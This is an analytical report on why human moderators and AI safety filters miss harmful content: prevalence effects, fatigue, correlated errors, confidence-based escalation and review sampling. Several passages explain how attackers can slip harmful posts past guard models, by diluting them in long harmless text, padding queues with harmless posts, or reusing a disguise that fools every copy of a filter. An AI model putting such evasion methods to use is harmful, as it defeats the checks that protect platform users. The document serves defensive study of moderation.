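In the study closest to actual moderation, *It’s Trying Too Hard to Look Real*, Mink, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 695 people in the United States to act as moderators and decide whether LinkedIn profiles were real or computer-generated. After an explanation of how people create fake profiles with AI, each participant rated 23 profiles, the first five as practice. All the profiles belonged to real people, but the participants didn't know that.

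The participants judged 40.8% of the profiles artificial, and all of those judgments were false alarms. The experiment can't show how many fakes they would have caught, so it gives no separation score. The researchers designed the task to encourage suspicion, and they warn that the false alarm rate could be different on a real platform.

These participants rejected about two in five genuine profiles, close to the 39% of truths that people disbelieved in Bond and DePaulo's data. The resemblance may be chance, but participants in lie-detection experiments generally know that some of the statements are lies, just as these participants expected some fake profiles. In an earlier experiment by Mink and colleagues, many of the 286 participants trusted AI-generated profiles and chose to connect with them.

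The participants' reasons show how little evidence they had. Some suspected AI when the grammar was flawless, and others when the writing was vague or clumsy. One person doubted a profile partly because they hadn't met many Black men named Adam.

Participants who saw only a name and photo judged 28% of Black women's profiles artificial, 34% of Black men's, 42% of white women's and 44% of white men's. Some explained that AI has trouble generating Black faces and hair. Among participants who saw only the text, the rates for all four groups were between 43% and 45%. Hiding the name and photo made the rates nearly equal, mainly by making participants more suspicious of Black users' profiles. A platform that hid names and photos would treat people more equally but wouldn't make fewer mistakes.

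About 18% of the participants had some moderation experience. An exploratory analysis found no significant effect of that experience on their judgments, although the researchers hadn't designed the study to test this.

### When a reviewer needs to detect lying

Most moderation decisions don't depend on whether the author is lying. A nude image or an advertisement for illegal drugs breaks the rules even if its author is sincere. The same is usually true of false medical advice, since a person who believes in a dangerous cure can do as much harm as one who is lying. The reviewer has to find out whether the advice is false. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) calls fact-checking the gold standard for this.

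Lying matters when a rule depends on something the reviewer can't see in the content. A hotel review can read the same whether or not its author stayed there. A user who appeals a removal may say that someone else was using the account, or that they quoted a slur to condemn it. In such cases, the platform should look for evidence outside the statement, such as a booking, the login history or the rest of the thread. A claim of identity needs the kind of separate check described earlier.

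Sometimes a reviewer has no evidence to check a claim against, for example when a user says that a threat was a joke. The reviewer then has to weigh the harm each mistake could do, as with emergency data requests. A trained classifier might help decide which cases to examine first, but it is too inaccurate to determine whether a user is lying, even if a moderator would accept its result. For a suicide threat, the platform should act as if the person means it, because offering help to someone who doesn't need it does far less harm than ignoring someone who does.

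## Rare violations, fatigue and high volume

Levine warns that accuracy with one mix of truths and lies doesn't carry over to another, and the same applies to harmful posts. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A moderator might therefore miss an undisguised threat in a queue of mostly harmless posts but catch the same threat in a queue full of violations.

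### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains this by distinguishing a moderator's ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones and the amount of evidence the moderator wants before calling a post harmful. In this model, every post gives the moderator some impression of harm. Harmful posts give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from harmful and harmless posts overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision threshold, written c, is how strong an impression must be for the moderator to call a post harmful, measured from halfway between the averages.

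Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, calculate both from the hit rate H, which is the same as recall, and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a positive threshold means they lean toward leaving posts up.

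If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of posts that are harmful. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, this gives:

| Harmful posts | Best threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The posts are equally hard to judge in every row, and only the share that is harmful differs. When 10% are harmful, a reviewer who kept the first threshold would misjudge about 16% of posts, compared with 7% at the higher threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes sense if the moderator's employer counts all errors equally, but less sense if misses do more harm than false alarms. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold when 10% of posts are harmful is 0 again.

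The separation measure used earlier falls from 0.68 to 0.44 between the first two rows, even though sensitivity stays the same. A drop in separation can therefore come from a shifted threshold as well as from a trick that makes posts harder to judge.

An attacker could also get more harmful posts through just by adding harmless ones. Suppose a queue holds 100 harmful posts and 100 harmless ones, and 16 of the harmful posts get through. If the attacker adds 800 harmless posts and the moderators adjust as the formula predicts, 54 of the harmful posts get through. This would work only if the extra posts reached human reviewers, for instance through false reports, and the moderators noticed that violations had become rarer.

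### What experiments show

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage or tumours in scans. When 1–30% of the images contained a target, people's thresholds for reporting one were about 1.8 standard deviations higher than when roughly half did. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell images with targets from those without, barely differed. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

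The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked the data to include more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. But the effect on errors can be large. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

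According to a leading account, people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. If so, a moderator checking a long video could stop watching before the violation appears.

The prevalence effect seems to depend on people knowing that targets are rare. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the threshold shift was larger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues had novices and medical professionals look for abnormal blood cells without telling them how common these were. When abnormal cells were rare and participants received feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report them, though the professionals somewhat less so. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect.

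Habits also persist after the mix of cases changes. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that people who had received feedback while judging mostly harmless skin lesions remained more cautious about reporting disease in the next set.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people counted more neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare, and more borderline research proposals as unethical once unethical proposals became rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. It occurs most reliably when a category has no clear boundary, as with hate speech and harassment. Moderators rarely learn immediately whether a decision was right, so rarity could make them too lenient or too strict.

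The test closest to moderation involves identity documents. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals missed fake IDs when fakes were rare, and that feedback on an unbalanced mix of real and fake IDs contributed to these misses.

The effect seems to be untested in content moderation, as no published experiment appears to have varied the share of violations in working moderators' queues. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, list moderation among the fields where the effect may differ in strength and form.

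Violations are probably rare in at least some of those queues. According to X's transparency report for 2024, cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), users reported hate speech 66.9 million times and X removed just over 2 million posts for it, almost all with human review. That is about three removals per hundred reports, although several reports can concern the same post.

### When majority votes fail

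A common safeguard is to have several people judge the same item and accept the majority's answer. This usually removes some errors, but Epping and colleagues found a case in which it adds them. Their participants judged pictures of white blood cells rather than posts, deciding whether each cell was a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia.

The researchers reanalysed an experiment with 57 students, some of whom mainly saw sets in which 10% of the cells were blasts. These students knew the percentage and received no feedback during the main task. On average, they missed 51.1% of the blasts. When the researchers took the majority of seven randomly drawn judgments of each picture, the miss rate was even higher. In a similar experiment in which 25% of the cells were blasts, majorities missed fewer than individuals did.

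If three people each miss a target with probability m, independently of one another, the majority misses it when at least two of them do:

M = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

With m = 0.511, this is 0.133 + 0.383 = 0.516, so the miss rate rises from 51.1% to about 51.6%. The same reasoning gives the figures for seven people:

| One person misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
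| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |

The increase in the middle row is tiny, but a platform would be paying two or six extra people without catching anything more. The formula also assumes that every item is equally hard. In practice, a majority vote tends to fix errors on items that most people get right, but it tends to confirm errors on items that most people get wrong, which are likely to include well-disguised posts.

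Removing a post when any one of three reviewers objects would cut misses to about 13% (0.511³) if their errors were independent, but could nearly triple false alarms. People who share expectations tend to make the same errors, which reduces the benefit.

### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on those. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for two of the four groups and in 50% for the other two. Among the unlabelled images, 20% showed blasts in every group. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other estimated the probability of a blast.

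When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered people's threshold for calling a cell a blast.

The researchers also corrected the probability estimates after the fact, which they call recalibration. If p is the original estimate and q the corrected one,

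ln[q/(1 − q)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

The researchers chose α and β to make the estimates fit the pictures with known answers. When only 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts, correcting each person's estimates separately raised individual misses to around 60%. The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected estimates and recalibrated the average. Before this second step, roughly three-quarters of the pictures with an average estimate between 29% and 43% showed blasts. As an illustration, with α = 1, a β of 1.7 would turn an estimate of 36% into 75%.

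The recalibrated group estimates missed about 9% of the blasts, with about 3% false alarms, while ordinary votes by nine people missed 28%. Both figures come from the groups with 20% blasts in their feedback, so the improvement didn't depend on balanced feedback.

Recalibration might help less against deception. With a positive α, the formula can raise or lower the estimates but can't change their order. It can catch a harmful post that made moderators slightly suspicious. But if a disguise works so well that a harmful post gets the same estimate as some harmless ones, any correction that catches it will also flag those harmless ones.

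Balanced feedback would expose moderators to more harmful material, a drawback it doesn't have with blood cells. A short session might be enough, though. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a brief block with many targets and feedback lowered people's thresholds, and the change lasted into later blocks with few targets and no feedback. But just mixing in test cases doesn't always help. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did no better than having two people check every scan.

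A platform can change the mix of content that labellers see without distorting its statistics. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples risky and widely viewed content more heavily, then weights the results to keep the prevalence estimate unbiased. A language model does the labelling in that system, but the same sampling could give human labellers more violations.

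### Fatigue, quotas and distress

An abstract from Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled randomly grouped tweets in batches of 50. In all five versions of the task, they were less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive if it came later in the batch.

Fatigue could explain this, but annotators could also have grown used to offensive language or changed their standard after seeing worse examples. Fewer labels could mean fewer false alarms as well as more misses. The design of the task also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

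*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports a survey of moderators at one company, with an 80% response rate. This survey and an earlier one found moderate to severe psychological distress in 25–33% of moderators. Those who saw disturbing content daily reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. This is a correlation, and the findings concern moderators' health, not how many violations they miss.

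Workload and monitoring add to the strain. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, cite press interviews in which moderators said that having their accuracy constantly measured was as stressful as a quota. Tired, distressed people working to a target probably miss more violations. But the prevalence research doesn't prove this, because Caruso and colleagues found that time limits had no reliable effect on the threshold shift.

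Making the content milder has had mixed results. Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments on a fictional news site. Some participants saw the comments unchanged. For others, software covered the name of the targeted group, rewrote offensive expressions in milder language, or did both and let them click to see the original.

Participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, but they reported no less fatigue or negative emotion afterwards. In interviews, they still described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and recall was slightly higher in the groups that saw rewritten comments. A session of 100 comments is weak evidence about a full shift, so the system might still help people who do this work every day.

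Das and colleagues had better results with pictures. Crowd workers sorted 180 images into sexual, graphic and safe content. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. When workers could uncover small areas with the mouse, they were about as accurate as without blurring, and the work had less emotional impact. Blurring can reveal a large shape hidden in an optical illusion, but it obscures ordinary details, so moderators need to be able to switch it on and off.

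### Repeated claims

High volume can also make false claims more believable. People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* draws on 182 studies.

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether repetition makes headlines seem more accurate to moderators in India and the Philippines. The 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true and 45.3% of the new ones, a relative increase of 7%.

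Repetition raised belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. It apparently made moderators more willing to believe headlines in general, without clearly changing their ability to tell true from false. One exposure had only a small effect, but Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the effect grows with further exposures. Someone who posts the same false claim from many accounts could therefore make a moderator slightly more likely to believe it with each copy the moderator reads.

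In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some judged how accurate the headlines were when they first saw them, instead of how interesting they were. This removed the effect for false headlines. Checking posts against a rule about false claims might protect moderators in the same way, but a moderator who checks a post only for nudity or slurs has no reason to consider whether its claims are true.

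### Misses by filters

A filter that judges each post separately doesn't tire, and earlier posts can't change its threshold. It can still miss harmful content when the same input contains a lot of harmless text.

Chen, Wu and Hu (*LongGuard*, 2026) placed harmful samples inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 filters on the result, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the inputs grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall fell from 76% to 25%, while the share of safe inputs that the filters passed changed by only about one percentage point on average. When the researchers instead filled the long inputs with copies of the harmful sample, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length.

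The comparison with a tired moderator is only an analogy, since a filter has the same trouble with its first long document as with its thousandth. The published rates for Llama Guard 3 also don't quite match the prevalence effect. They imply that its threshold rose from 0.5 to 1.6, as a person's might, but also that its sensitivity, or ability to tell harmful inputs from safe ones, fell from 1.8 to just over 1. People's sensitivity generally did not fall in the prevalence experiments.

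In the longest inputs, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of the harmful samples, while WildGuard caught almost none. Splitting long inputs into chunks helped, but each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly half of harmless 32-chunk documents.

Some filters never receive the end of a long text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a filter that limits part of its input to 256 tokens. In a test of whether answers matched a source passage, the limit cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens.

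A closer parallel to the prevalence effect appears when a model judges many items at once. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were harmful. Recall fell as harmful sentences became a smaller share of the list. The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that models have an implicit expectation of how common harm is, but they did not measure that expectation, and the models were small ones from 2024. Still, a platform that puts many posts into one request to save money should check whether its filter misses more harmful posts that way.

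Rarity can also make a filter miss more violations, without any psychological bias, if people raise its threshold to preserve precision. If the threshold and the difficulty of the posts stay the same, rarity lowers precision, as in the earlier calculation for brand-safety videos, but leaves the miss rate unchanged. A filter that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts has a precision of 83% when 10% of posts are harmful, and 31% when 1% are. To get back to 83%, the platform would have to raise the threshold until misses rose from 10% to about 38%, assuming the bell curves used above.

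A different threshold won't rescue a filter with low sensitivity. In data from Yue and Vance, one hate speech classifier at its usual threshold caught 16% of the news comments that human raters had called toxic and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. Its sensitivity works out at about 0.6, so moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other. (The classifier's job was to detect hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity.)

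Filters can also learn to miss what their human annotators missed. When Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ordinary group votes that had missed 28% of the blasts, the classifiers missed 24%. In the experiment with batches of tweets, hate speech models trained on labels from the five versions of the task differed considerably, but the experiment didn't establish that models missed more because annotators had labelled fewer of the later tweets. Platforms that train filters on moderators' decisions, as Meta does, could test this by comparing filters trained on labels from the beginning and the end of a shift.

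## How often a second reviewer catches what the first missed

A filter trained on moderators' decisions can learn to miss the same posts they miss. A moderator who checks the filter's decisions will then catch fewer of its mistakes than you would expect from the separate error rates of the filter and the moderator. The number of harmful posts that get past both also depends on how many of the filter's misses reach a moderator.

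### The joint miss rate

If the platform removes anything that either reviewer flags, a harmful post stays up only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(human misses, given that the filter missed)

The last term is the moderator's miss rate on posts that have already fooled the filter, rather than on all posts. Posts that fooled the filter may be harder than average.

Suppose 10,000 harmful posts arrive, the filter misses 10% of them, and moderators miss 20% of the harmful posts they review. These numbers are invented, and real filters can miss much more. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), filters caught 48% of harmful social media content on average.

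The filter in the example misses 1,000 posts. If its errors and the moderators' errors are independent, moderators miss 20% of those, and 200 posts get through.

Independence is unlikely, since a vague post is hard for everyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two reviewers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

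Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the reviewers miss more of the same posts. With a correlation of 0.3, the first term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. The sum is 0.056, so 560 posts get through. Moderators still miss 20% of all harmful posts, but 56% of those the filter missed.

Both results assume that moderators review every post. If the platform instead escalates only 30% of the 1,000 posts that the filter missed, the other 700 stay up however accurate the moderators are, because no one reviews them. Moderators also miss 20% of the 300 they receive, or 60 posts, so 760 stay up in total even if their errors are independent of the filter's.

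In general, if the filter misses a share m of harmful posts, the platform escalates a share e of those misses, and moderators miss a share h of what they receive, then

share that gets through = m[(1 − e) + eh]

### What a trick does to the calculation

An attacker with a good disguise faces a much higher miss rate than the average. Suppose a trick makes the filter miss 90% of harmful posts. If it is a one-sided vulnerability that affects only models, moderators still miss 20%. If it is a shared vulnerability, suppose they miss 70%. Out of 10,000 disguised posts, the number that get through is:

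| Share of the filter's misses escalated | Trick that fools only models | Trick that fools both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,800 | 6,300 |
| 30% | 6,840 | 8,190 |
| 5% | 8,640 | 8,865 |

When moderators review every post, their ability to see through the model-only trick keeps thousands of posts off the platform. When the platform escalates 5% of the filter's misses, that ability makes a difference of only 225 posts. It doesn't help if the filter passes a post confidently and nobody escalates it. For example, most readers could read the styled text that defeated text filters, but a platform benefits from this only if some of those posts reach a person.

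The two kinds of trick therefore call for different responses. Raising escalation from 5% to 100% stops 6,840 more posts that use the model-only trick, but only 2,565 more that use the shared trick. To counter the shared trick, the platform would also need to give moderators something that makes it easier to spot, such as the rest of the thread or a tool that reveals hidden text.

Tricks that fool both the filter and moderators make their errors correlated overall, even if the errors are independent among posts that use a trick and among posts that don't. Suppose that 10% of harmful posts use a trick. The filter misses 55% of these posts and 5% of the rest, and moderators miss 65% of these posts and 15% of the rest. Overall, the filter misses 10% of harmful posts and moderators miss 20%. Out of 10,000 harmful posts, 425 get past both, compared with 200 if moderators missed 20% of each group.

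### Escalating the least confident verdicts

A platform doesn't know which of its filter's verdicts are wrong, so it commonly escalates the ones with low confidence. This works only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

The *Safety-Flag* benchmark (Hu, 2026) tests this with about 1,400 items from seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Six open general-purpose models decided whether to flag each item, and a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Hu then set aside the least confident half of the verdicts, as if for human review, and measured the error rate in the half left to the models. The last column below is calculated from the other figures. Random selection would send 50% of errors to people.

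| Model | Misses | False alarms | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half | Share of errors sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9% | 19% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 27% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54% | 10% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Selecting by confidence worked better than random selection for every model, but the benefit varied a lot. It was smallest for OLMo, the model that missed the most harmful content. Most of the errors left in OLMo's confident half must have been misses, because it made too few false alarms to account for them.

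OLMo was also the best calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked, meaning its confidence came closest to matching how often it was right. Good calibration evidently doesn't guarantee that a model is more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones. All six models were overconfident. A standard correction cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, so the platform would escalate the same posts as before.

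No large platform could have people review half of its posts, and with less review, people would see fewer of the models' errors. The models in the table are also small and date from 2024. Most of the datasets contain ordinary harmful content rather than deliberately disguised content, so the results are weak evidence of how confident a model would be about a post designed to look harmless.

There is less evidence on attacks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine filters and found that several made most of their decisions with 90–100% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points. An F1 score that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can't explain the whole gap,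 and WildGuard must often have been right with low confidence. Escalating those correct verdicts would waste moderators' time.

The way a platform trains its filter also affects which errors reach a second reviewer. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to find hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Classifiers trained on human-labelled data made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. For those trained on a larger set labelled by language models, the range was 11–30% or 21–39%, depending on the language model. The machine-labelled data cost about a tenth as much and often produced more accurate classifiers. A platform that switches to it could have fewer errors overall, but a review system that checks only low-confidence decisions would miss a larger share of them.

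### Other ways to choose posts for review

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a filter is wrong. The second model used the filter's probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether the filter had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. GPT-4o mini, acting as the filter, gave about 900 verdicts on text, 150 of them wrong. The published scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of these errors by escalating 148 items, while a simple confidence rule caught about 117 but escalated 331.

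Results on video were less consistent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the learned rule escalated only 20 of roughly 300 videos and caught about 8 of 45 errors, while a simple rule escalated 90 and caught about 30. The researchers count this as a saving, because they price a human review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. Ignoring any new mistakes the reviewer makes, escalation is worthwhile when

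q(1 − h) > cost of a review / cost of a mistake

where q is the chance that the filter is wrong and h is the chance that the person misses the error too. At a ratio of 0.64, even a perfect reviewer should see only verdicts that are more likely wrong than right. If missing a credible threat costs 100 times as much as a review, a perfect reviewer should see any post with more than a 1% chance of being one. When a trick also fools people, h is high and escalation is worth less.

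A platform can also have people review the posts with the highest harm scores, including those that score too low for automatic removal. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested this on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, labelled by native speakers of eight languages. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and no score cutoff removed most of them without also removing many harmless ones. But reviewers could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

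The other half was spread over the remaining 97%. In a simulation using the moderator numbers Twitter had reported, reviewing the top-ranked tweets prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, on average across six languages. A disguise that lowers a post's score moves it down this ranking, possibly so far that moderators don't have time to read it.

### How much people's and models' errors overlap

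Two recent studies gave people and models the same questions. They offer the best available estimates of how much human and model errors overlap, although neither study involved disguised posts.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, recognising deception by AI systems and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right only 36.7% of the time, whereas it would still have been right 62.5% of the time if its errors were independent of Sonnet's.

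The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. At that correlation, 692 of the 10,000 harmful posts in the invented example would get through, compared with 200 if the errors were independent. This is only a rough guide, because a correlation measured at one error rate may not hold at another. The researchers also chose tasks on which models did fairly badly, and their raters were not moderators.

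People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy to 78%. The researchers tested rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human or model answers. On average, even the best rule for each combination was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and GPT-5 mini was wrong on 8.9% of items. Using confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the model's own. GPT-5 mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

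### How much different models' errors overlap

A second model is much cheaper than a person, but its errors tend to overlap more with the first model's than a person's do. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of a person and a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

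Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If k reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional models would bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

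Human raters in the same data were worth 4.0–5.8 votes. That range is probably too high, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If most people made the same mistake, it would count as the right answer, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

Choosing a second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims. With one way of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate second model can cancel out the benefit of lower correlation, because the formula's p₁p₂ term doesn't depend on correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate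 models tend to make more similar errors.

Correlations between pairs also understate the risk that a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates based on pairs predicted. No voting rule can recover the right answer in those cases, because none of the models gave it.

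Agreement between models is therefore a risky reason to skip human review. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system for Korean hate speech that calls in people only when its model moderators disagree. The models all agreed on 143 posts, but they were wrong on 14 of them. Three Korean annotators had all agreed on the labels for those 14, so the posts were apparently clear to people, but the system would not have sent them to a human reviewer.

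However, ordinary errors may be a poor guide to attacks. Among the 198 attacks shared in online communities, success on one model poorly predicted success on another, while the styled text defeated filters from several companies. One likely reason is that a jailbreak can depend on how developers trained a particular model, whereas every company's text filters lack the same visual information.

### Reusing a trick that works

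A filter usually gives the same verdict to the same post each time. When Hu repeated tests with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the error rates was at most 1.2 percentage points and usually zero. An attacker who finds a disguise that works can therefore reuse it, and every copy of the filter will probably fail in the same way. Rewording the filter's instructions may not change much either. When Hu paraphrased the policy, the model still leaned toward the same kind of error, either misses or false alarms, in 11 of 12 tests.

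Human moderators are less consistent than language model filters. Agreement among the annotators in the TikTok study was only 0.43–0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This inconsistency is usually a problem, but it also means that a trick that fools one moderator may not fool another.

Suppose each moderator independently misses 80% of posts disguised in a certain way, and an attacker uploads ten copies of one such post, each of which goes to a different moderator. The chance that at least one moderator catches a copy is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Software that matches posts against known violations, as Meta's does, can then remove the rest. A filter that misses the first copy will probably miss all ten.

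As with phishing emails, the same variation helps an attacker who needs only one success. If each support agent turns away 80% of impostors, an impostor who calls ten agents has an 89% chance of getting past at least one.

After the platform discovers a trick, models have an advantage over moderators because developers can update every copy of a filter at once, although the update may not stop a slightly different version of the trick. Moderators have to learn about it one by one, and the phishing trials suggest that a short lesson changes people's behaviour very little. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a team of moderators learns to recognise a new disguise.

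The time it takes to discover a flaw therefore matters a great deal. The Instagram flaw stayed open for more than six weeks, and attackers used it on thousands of accounts in that time.

### Finding what the filter passed

A platform can look for confident misses by reviewing a random sample of posts that the filter passed. Because the sample doesn't depend on the filter's confidence, it can include posts that fooled the filter completely. Tonneau and colleagues used this method and found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later.

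Random samples are much better for measuring misses than for removing them. A sample of 1% of passed posts would contain about seven of the 700 misses that nobody escalated in the example. It may also take a long time to turn up a rare trick. If a trick appears in a share q of passed posts and moderators miss a share h of those, the number of posts they must review for a 95% chance of catching at least one is about

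n = 3 / [q(1 − h)]

For a trick used in one passed post in 100,000, with moderators who miss 20%, that is 375,000 reviews.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest weight their sample toward risky and widely viewed posts, which finds more ordinary violations for the same effort. But it could find fewer disguised ones, since a post that fools the scoring model gets a low risk score. If the trick also fools the language model that labels the sample, the estimate will leave those posts out. False alarms raise the estimate. When 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are of harmless posts.

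Reviewing cases that the AI didn't flag can make a system less dependent on the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target fell from 21 to 17 with AI-only review, and from 27 to 25 when staff also did ordinary reviews.

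User reports come from people who see the post as it appears on screen, so they can catch disguises that fool only models. They are less useful when the audience welcomes the content. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report material they went looking for, and the measured prevalence of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports also arrive after people have seen the post, and a moderator still has to agree with them. Meta's reviewers, for example, left up both monkey-emoji posts after a total of 74 people had reported them.

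A second filter can check every post before anyone sees it. If it misses 20% of harmful posts and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first filter's, it will flag 440 of the first filter's 1,000 misses, and the platform can send the posts the filters disagree on to moderators. But if the 10,000 harmful posts are among a million posts and the second filter wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, moderators would also receive nearly 20,000 harmless posts, and the prevalence effect could make them miss more of the 440 harmful ones.

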